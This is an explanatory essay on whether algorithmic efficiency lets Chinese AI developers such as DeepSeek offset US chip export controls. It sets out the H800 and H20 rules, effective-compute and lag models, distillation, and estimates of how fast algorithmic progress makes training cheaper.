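# Can algorithmic efficiency offset hardware restrictions in AI development? Evidence from DeepSeek-R1 and earlier cases

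## What the chip restrictions limit and what efficiency means

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On several benchmarks R1 matched or beat o1, a reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had released months earlier. For more than two years, the United States had restricted China's access to the chips used to train such models. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the general-purpose model underneath R1, cost just $5.6 million. On 27 January the share price of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, fell 17%. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, put the loss in market value at roughly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history.

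Investors and policymakers both worried that developers could build equally good models with fewer or worse chips. The world might then need fewer chips, and denying them to a rival would achieve less. Some commentators concluded that the restrictions had backfired. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, argued instead that DeepSeek had benefited from gaps in the rules. Judging between these views requires knowing what the rules denied DeepSeek, which was less than the phrase "cut off from the best chips" suggests.

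### Accelerators and the uses of compute

A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly passes text through the network, measures how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusts the parameters. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on big grids of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses or has available.

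An accelerator's usefulness depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch numbers from memory, as well as its arithmetic speed. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the processor to a very fast assembly-line worker who stands idle whenever parts arrive late. Large models also need hundreds or thousands of chips working together and constantly exchanging partial results. If the links between them are slow, the chips wait for each other.

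Developers use compute in three ways. The final training run produces the model that the company releases, and the FLOP used in it are that model's training compute. Experiment compute goes to trial runs before and alongside the final run, which RAND likens to a chemist trying many mixtures and throwing most of them away. The third use is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or to generate data. Training a reasoning model also requires inference, because the model learns by producing huge numbers of attempts at problems. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, describes the speed of generating those attempts as a critical bottleneck.

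A company short of chips can still complete one impressive training run by taking chips away from experiments or making its users wait. A single strong model is therefore weak evidence about how short of compute its developer is.

### The rules from October 2022 to December 2024

Governments that want to slow a rival's AI development have few things to restrict other than chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects made through a very concentrated supply chain. This difference also makes efficiency gains a problem for chip controls, because a better method can cross a border in a published paper.

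The American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its first rule on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), dates from 7 October 2022. It required a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse, for any chip that reached two limits at once:

- **Arithmetic.** Trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more. A chip doing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers sits exactly on the line.
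- **Links.** The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

Nvidia's two leading accelerators, the A100 and the newer H100, reached both limits. The H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score near 15,800, more than three times the arithmetic limit. But the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below only one. It slowed the links and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800.

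According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took a year to publish a correction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count. A chip now fell under the main restriction if it scored at least 4,800 on arithmetic alone. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a score of 1,600 was also enough if the chip had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. A lower tier, starting in part at 2,400, covered chips just short of the main limit. Exporters of those chips had to notify the government, which could then demand a licence. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, so Chinese companies had many months to buy H800s legally.

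Nvidia responded with the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as an H100 with fewer processing cores. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, observed that Nvidia had placed its new chips for China right at the limits for both performance and density. The H20's calculated score is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold.

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked in layers and mounted next to the processor. Nearly every advanced accelerator depends on it. The threshold was so low that every stack then in production exceeded it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls*. The measure affected Chinese chipmakers most. Huawei's flagship AI processors, for example, still relied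 on Samsung's memory, according to CSIS. But Nvidia could go on selling the H20 with its high-bandwidth memory. The rule came only weeks before R1, too late to have had much effect on how DeepSeek trained it.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit FLOP per second) | 990 | 990 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
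| Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence | until October 2022 | until November 2023 | yes, as of January 2025 |

NVIDIA advertises twice this arithmetic speed for the H100, but its figure assumes a shortcut that skips half the numbers in a calculation, which the export rules do not count. The H20's speed is calculated from RAND's estimate that it is 6.7 times slower than the H100. Sources disagree about the speed of the H800's links. CSIS gives 300 GB/s, while the Congressional Research Service describes a cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, which fits the A100 and A800 better. The table uses the figures from Zhao and colleagues, who trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and report a cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The only other loss they mention is in very high-precision arithmetic, which is important for scientific simulation but matters little for training language models.

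So the H800 lost more than half its link speed but kept its arithmetic speed. DeepSeek needed real skill to design V3 around the slow links, but the chips themselves were still powerful. The H20 would have limited DeepSeek much more. At full arithmetic speed, 2,048 H800s would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) in just under six days, while 2,048 H20s would need 38. Real runs take longer because no cluster keeps every chip busy all the time, but the ratio matters more here than the exact times. A developer could also finish in six days with about 13,700 H20s. The 2023 rule therefore made a large training run slower and more expensive, but still possible.

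The number of accelerators mattered even with the better chip. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 accelerators but deployed just over two thousand, citing "policy and regulatory constraints".

The H20 is far better at inference than its arithmetic speed implies. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch parameters and stored results from the earlier text, and it does little arithmetic on each byte it fetches. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but much of that capacity goes unused when it serves a single user. The H20 can perform only 37, but it reads each byte faster. RAND wanted the H20 restricted too because reasoning models do a lot of inference, and the rules still let Chinese companies buy a good chip for it.

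### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a model needs to reach a given capability with the algorithms, data and training methods in use. The name is slightly misleading, since cleaner or better-chosen training data counts just as much as a better algorithm. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines progress in algorithmic efficiency by comparing it with using more compute.

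Suppose a laboratory needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that solves 70% of some set of problems. It then finds a better method and reaches 70% with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is 3, because the laboratory would have had to triple its compute to get the same benefit the old way. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

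If the laboratory uses its original 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the new method, its effective compute is 27 × 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model matches what the old method would have produced with three times the compute, and presumably scores well above 70%.

The main difficulty with treating efficiency as a substitute for chips is that competitors with more chips can use the same methods. In the example, a rival with a third of the laboratory's compute can reach 70% with the new method, but if the laboratory adopts it too, the laboratory again has three times the rival's effective compute. An efficiency gain favours the side with fewer chips only when the other side lacks it or cannot make equal use of it.

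An efficiency method may also help a developer with more chips more than one with fewer. The calculation above assumes that the method is worth a factor of 3 at every size of training run, but some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute. Such a method may be worth little in a small run and a great deal in a very large one.

Discussions of DeepSeek often mention two techniques, mixture of experts and distillation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its network for each token, or piece of text. V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from for about 3% of the training compute. Distillation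 saves compute for whoever does it, but someone must first train the stronger model.

### Three meanings of "offset"

The claim that efficiency can offset chip restrictions might mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

In the least demanding sense, efficiency offsets a restriction if the restricted developer can reach a capability that others already have. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve, and the yearly fall is called catch-up progress. If it is threefold, a developer with one-ninth of the compute used for the original model can reproduce its capability two years later, or sooner if it can distil from the original. R1 is fairly strong evidence of offsetting in this sense, because catching up took only months. For some purposes, this sense matters most. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2022 rule partly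 by the use of advanced computing in designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and a capability that helps with such work is dangerous even when it arrives late.

A restricted developer might also hope to keep its capability lag constant, where the lag is the time between the leader reaching some level and the follower reaching it. In a simple example, a leader and a follower start with equal effective compute. The leader's training compute triples every year and its methods become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows ninefold. The follower adopts every new method at once, but restrictions hold its compute flat, so its effective compute only triples each year. It reaches the leader's year-one level in year two, and the leader's year-two level in year four. Efficiency does offset the restrictions in the sense that the follower eventually reaches every level, but the lag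 grows by a year for each year that the leader advances. To hold the lag steady on flat compute, the follower's methods would have to improve ninefold a year while the leader's improved threefold.

These growth rates are invented, and real restrictions do not freeze a country's compute. But the lag is probably the fairest measure of the policy against its stated goal. CSIS quotes Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, describing that goal in September 2022 as "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. One model release cannot show whether a lead is growing or shrinking, because that takes at least two measurements some time apart, and preferably many more.

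The most ambitious claim is that efficiency lets a restricted developer match the frontier, meaning the best models that exist at the time. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need methods ten times as efficient, and would need to keep them secret. DeepSeek published much of what it had learned. RAND pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each with access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, could apply the same discoveries to larger training runs, if they had not already made them in private. An advantage from published methods lasts roughly until competitors copy them. Staying level with a better-equipped leader would therefore require a steady supply of new methods, and finding them also takes compute for experiments.

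## Under what conditions better algorithms can replace chips

The gap in effective compute between a leader and a follower with fewer chips is the product of two ratios:

leader's effective compute ÷ follower's effective compute = (leader's gain ÷ follower's gain) × (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides use the same methods equally well, however good those methods become. But shared progress soon lets the side with less compute do what the leader could do a year or two earlier, so it is easy to mistake a steady gap for a closing one.

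### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the two sides of this with a simple model. A developer spends some amount of money on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations produce. Both improve over time, with two results:

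- **Access effect.** A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5.
- **Performance effect.** A given budget buys better performance each year. This is as true of the largest budget as of the smallest.

In their illustration, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well past X, so the spread of X to the others doesn't show that the large investor has lost its lead.

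The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and everyone benefits equally from improvements. Pilz and colleagues think both assumptions are too favorable to small developers. Spending on compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, and those companies have become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. However, a developer doesn't need to train a model if it can download or steal a finished one.

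Chip restrictions also create inequality between developers, because part of the fall in training costs comes from better hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI accelerators doubled about every two years. A restricted developer misses some of that improvement and has to rely more on better algorithms.

### How far behind a tenfold gap leaves the follower

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both use the same methods, which become three times as efficient every year. If the follower's compute is fixed, its effective compute triples yearly. It reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where 3^*t* = 10:

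*t* = log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years

If the follower's compute also quadruples every year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the wait falls to log 10 ÷ log 12 years, or 11 months. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows fortyfold a year and the wait is 7.5 months.

If the leader's compute also quadruples every year, the leader still has ten times the follower's compute, and the lag stays at 11 months, or 7.5 with the faster progress. The compute gap does not narrow, but someone comparing release dates would see the follower repeat each of the leader's results within a year and might reasonably conclude that chips hardly matter. Faster progress in methods shortens the lag even though the leader benefits from it just as much.

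A private gain, by contrast, narrows the gap. If the follower discovers methods that triple its effective compute and the leader doesn't have them, the leader's advantage in effective compute falls from a factor of 10 to 3.3.

| Yearly growth in the follower's effective compute | Lag with the same methods | Lag with a private threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (methods only) | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
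| 12 times (methods 3, compute 4) | 11 months | 6 months |
| 40 times (methods 10, compute 4) | 7.5 months | 4 months |

When methods improve threefold a year, a follower with a private threefold gain is one year ahead of the leader in methods. To match the leader overall, the follower would have to be 2.1 years ahead in methods and stay that far ahead.

The table's figures also apply only if the compute gap stays constant. If restrictions froze the follower's compute while the leader's kept quadrupling each year, and methods improved threefold each year, the lag would start at 2.1 years and grow by about 15 months for every year the leader advanced.

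These growth rates are assumptions. The fourfold figure for compute matches the trend Pilz and colleagues cite, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010. The rate of progress in methods is much less certain. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a personal best guess of around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of 5 to 13 months across that interval. The uncertainty also makes it hard to infer a compute gap from a lag. A lag of 7.5 months implies a tenfold gap if methods improve tenfold a year, but less than a fivefold gap if they improve threefold.

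### Inventing, copying and learning from a rival's model

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho considers three ways that developers with about a tenth of the frontier's compute could gain an advantage the leader doesn't share. That ratio is realistic, since in 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

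The follower could overtake the leader only by inventing new methods faster. This is somewhat plausible, because a shortage of chips pushes researchers towards methods that save compute, and a risky idea takes less compute to test when the training run is small. Ho cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as evidence of great research taste.

But testing ideas takes compute too, and experiments account for most of what AI developers spend on compute. Some inventions are also worth more in larger training runs, which favours the leader. Money also attracts talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Ho notes that modern language models, scaling laws (the formulas that relate compute to performance) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. But those companies also had more money and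 researchers, so their record doesn't by itself show that having more chips made the difference. Ho concedes that the inventions may not have needed much compute.

**Copying** a method takes fewer resources than discovering it. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from a rough public description. It scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several developers also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

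Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would advance further. Leaders can also copy followers, which is easy when followers publish their models. Ho also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying were enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

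**Training on a rival's outputs**, or distillation, is the route that Ho finds most promising. It favours the follower almost by definition, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho's rough estimate is that it saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of capabilities, and more on narrow ones. In the table above, a threefold saving would cut an 11-month lag to 6 months. There are limits:

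- Much smaller models cannot absorb everything the stronger model can do.
- Distilled models often do better on the benchmarks their developers aimed at than on other tasks.
- Leaders can keep their best models to themselves or to chosen customers.
- Broad reasoning ability usually requires reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, and the follower has to pay for that itself.

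Ho concludes that the three routes together probably do not make up for a tenfold disadvantage, but describes the overall evidence as "pretty limited" and doesn't rule out another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. The evidence on distillation mixes savings in training data with savings in model size, and nobody knows exactly how to convert either into compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how large private gains have been, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Efficiency differed widely between developers, with Microsoft using compute about 60 times as efficiently as the small developers that served as the baseline. Among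 the best-performing models, though, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

The regression puts DeepSeek's advantage over the small developers at only 2.3-fold, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10-fold, also very imprecise, so the results give no sign that DeepSeek's methods were better than OpenAI's. However, the main analysis excludes reasoning models, and therefore R1, and relies on outsiders' estimates of the compute behind many of the large proprietary models. It is decent evidence that big private gains exist, especially in small models, but weaker evidence about whether such a gain could bring a restricted developer to the frontier.

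Leaders may also be making growing gains that followers don't share. Ho's "wildcard" is that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. In April 2026 Ho thought the effect was noticeable at most. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development at around twice the speed of a year earlier. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the finding is roughly right, leaders now improve their methods faster than followers, and the lags in the table are too short.

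### Whether researchers can replace experiments

China has many capable AI researchers. Whether a developer with too few chips for experiments can compensate by hiring more researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, researchers and experiment compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits progress.

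Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for this:

research effort = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Comparing a leader whose *K* and *L* are both 1 with a follower whose *K* is 0.1 shows how much σ matters. For γ, the comparison uses two-thirds, the central guess in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for compute's share of research spending.

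| σ | Researchers the follower needs to match the leader's research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.5 times as many as the leader |
| 1 | 100 times as many |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |

At σ = 0.5, a follower with the leader's headcount manages 14% of the leader's research effort. Unlimited researchers would raise that to 15%.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms used much more of it per employee. A simple reading of these data gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

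They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the firm's largest models, rather than raw compute. Those experiments get more expensive as the models grow, even though each operation gets cheaper. The estimate then falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

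Neither estimate deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because holding training compute fixed also fixes the assumed experiment compute and leaves only headcount to vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

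Still, the two versions show that the answer depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is a reliable guide, a developer can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one at full size, and a shortage of chips matters much less. But small trials may miss methods whose benefits appear only at large scale. A follower could then become very good at training models of the size its chips allow, but learn little about training models as large as the leader's. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

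If algorithmic progress depends on experiments that need a lot of compute, chip restrictions also slow the invention of methods that might offset the restrictions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in its forecasts that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. A developer that is behind can partly avoid this slowdown by copying methods that others used their compute to develop, but it then depends on what the leaders publish or leak.

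### Diminishing returns to scale

So far a tenfold gap in effective compute has counted as equally serious at every scale. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it matters less and less as models grow. Their measure is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. They take a published scaling law in which loss depends on effective compute *C*:

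loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute is used. With 10^25 FLOP the leader's loss is 1.84, and with 10^24 the follower's is 1.90, a difference of 0.06. If both get a hundred times more effective compute, which takes less than two years at twelvefold growth a year, their losses fall to 1.77 and 1.80, a difference of 0.03. The compute gap is still tenfold and the lag is still 11 months, but the difference in loss has halved.

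Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 per training run with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from methods that improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware that improves 1.4-fold. The difference in loss grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from spreading.

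The assumption that the $1,000 developer gets better chips every year doesn't fit export controls. If that developer's hardware stops improving, the difference peaks about 40% higher and about five months later. It still shrinks afterwards, so the argument holds.

More seriously, loss may not measure what people care about. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers this kind of loss an excellent research tool, but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text. A loss curve for V3 would therefore miss most of what made R1 new. Gundlach and colleagues share some of this doubt. They attribute convergence to the limited number of skills needed to predict human text, and they are unsure what happens when models learn from their own attempts and go beyond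 that text. Their real-world data are also inconclusive. Among models sold at a similar price, the gap to the best model shrank, but among models of similar size it seemed to stay constant or widen.

Competition is another exception. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can win most of the profit, leaving a follower that is almost as fast with what may be very little.

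Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same research group, made the original claim much narrower. They proved that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, even if the leader's compute grows faster forever. On measures without a limit, the gap generally persists. (The exception is a measure that grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow: going from 10^12 to 10^24 FLOP raises log log *C* by only 0.3.)

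Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If the error rate is proportional to the loss above its irreducible minimum, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors at every scale.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Now:** errors per step | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.0% | 98.6% |
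| Longest task with a 50% chance of success | 693 steps | 495 steps |
| **Later:** errors per step | 0.01% | 0.014% |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.90% | 99.86% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success | 6,931 steps | 4,951 steps |

The follower has practically caught up on the short task, but its gap in the length of task it can complete has grown from about 200 steps to nearly 2,000. Someone who needs ten-step tasks done would be happy with either model, while someone who wants to automate a months-long project would pay a lot for the leader's model.

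Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to export controls. If a capability becomes useful or dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon, restricting compute only delays a rival whose methods or hardware keep improving exponentially. Restrictions can sustain a gap when more capability is always worth having. They also warn that even on measures with a limit, a rival can take a long time to catch up, and the gap often widens before it narrows.

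## Trend studies of how fast training gets cheaper

How long a tenfold compute gap delays a developer depends heavily on how fast methods improve, and published estimates of that rate range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Nearly all of these estimates come from datasets that record the release date, capability and training compute of existing models. Companies often keep the compute figures secret, so the datasets are small and rely partly on outsiders' guesses.

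### Fitting lines and fitting formulas

In the simpler method, the researcher picks a capability level and finds the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. On a graph of compute (log scale) against time, these models fall roughly along a line, and its slope is the rate of catch-up progress.

OpenAI published an early study of this kind, *AI and Efficiency*, in 2020. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented later open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute they needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the result as a 44-fold fall over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. For English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer (the network design behind most current language models)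 needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 design. That is nearly fourfold a year, so the rate varied a lot by task even when the same people measured it.

The other method fits a formula to all the models at once, including those that set no records. Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law that predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters *N* and the amount of text *D* in its training data. They added a term for time:

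loss = *A* ÷ (*N* × e^(*at*))^α + *B* ÷ (*D* × e^(*bt*))^β

Here *t* is the year of publication, counted from a reference year. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and more text than it has, by factors that grow at rates *a* and *b*. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate *a* + *b*. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2 ÷ (*a* + *b*) years.

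Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, after comparing about 90 versions of it. They estimated that compute needs halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on this result. It rounds the range to "2-6x per year" and compares it with growth of about fivefold a year in the compute used for the largest training runs.

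The same study found that compute had contributed more than methods. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold. In a separate calculation, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, however, and no pair of models in the data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not compelling evidence that a very small modern model could match a much larger one.

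### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Predicting text became a poor measure of what models could do once companies began training them to reason and write software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and stronger models score higher along an S-shaped curve. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

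To find how much of this came from better methods, they estimated how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, using families of models trained at different sizes with the same recipe. Their main result was that compute needs fell about sixfold a year, but the 95% intervals for different families ranged from twofold to fiftyfold.

The interval is so wide because a modest error in estimating the effect of compute produces a very large error in the estimated rate of progress. A rough calculation shows this, assuming capability rises 0.55 units a year while training compute grows fivefold. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.37 units, methods must be improving about sixfold a year to account for the rest. If it adds 0.30 units, the rate is about 14-fold, and if it adds 0.45, only about threefold.

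In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a separate line to the training compute needed to reach that score over time. For 2023 to 2025, the median line showed compute falling 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line gave 57-fold, rounded to 60× in the title.

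The individual lines give very different rates. The compute needed fell twofold a year at 50 points and almost 30,000-fold a year at 45 points. The line at 45 rests on six models released within seven months, and leaving it out would cut the weighted average from 57 to about 25. The median is much less sensitive to such outliers and seems the better summary. Scher's own overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

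| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, initial training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly initial training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, mostly initial training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
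| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up, including later training | 16- or 57-fold | 2 to 200 (around a guess of 20) |
| Anson Ho's judgement, February 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last two intervals are 80% ranges based on personal judgement, while the others are 95% statistical intervals. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still finds an improvement of several-fold a year believable because different methods point that way. One direct comparison supports the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates a twofold to fivefold improvement a year from this pair.

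The price of running AI models offers a check that does not depend on guesses about secret training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, after accounting for cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut this price 3.2-fold a year for openly available models at a fixed score on a hard science test. This is well below tenfold, but it measures the cost of inference, so it does not show how fast training gets cheaper.

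### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts as training. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then do post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. A measure of pre-training alone can miss differences in capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3.

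No study fully measures the gains from post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Ho's tenfold guess is higher than most measured rates partly because it is meant to include these gains.

Scher's figures are also high because they measure catch-up. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. For a leader, the relevant measure is how much more compute it would have needed to reach today's level with last year's methods. Nobody can observe that directly, because nobody trained a model that large with the older methods.

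Catch-up is the right measure for a restricted developer that wants to repeat what others have done. If its compute stays fixed at a tenth of the leader's, it needs 2.3 years to reach the leader's present level if efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, 10 months at Scher's median rate, and 7 months at the weighted average. However, the faster rates partly reflect distillation, which helps only with catching up.

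Distillation also distorts measured savings, because researchers normally leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. The savings are therefore weak evidence of how much compute it would have taken to produce the capability from scratch. Some researchers try to exclude distilled models, but this is difficult when developers don't disclose their training data.

Benchmarks cause a similar problem. Developers increasingly train their models on material that resembles popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Later models may therefore reach a given score with less compute but be worse at other work than earlier models with the same score. A commenter raised both points against Scher, who accepted them as important limitations. The commenter also noted that reasoning models use more compute each time someone runs them, so comparing training compute alone understates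 how much they need. Ho agrees that benchmark training inflates the estimates, but guesses the effect is fairly small because models generalise to some extent.

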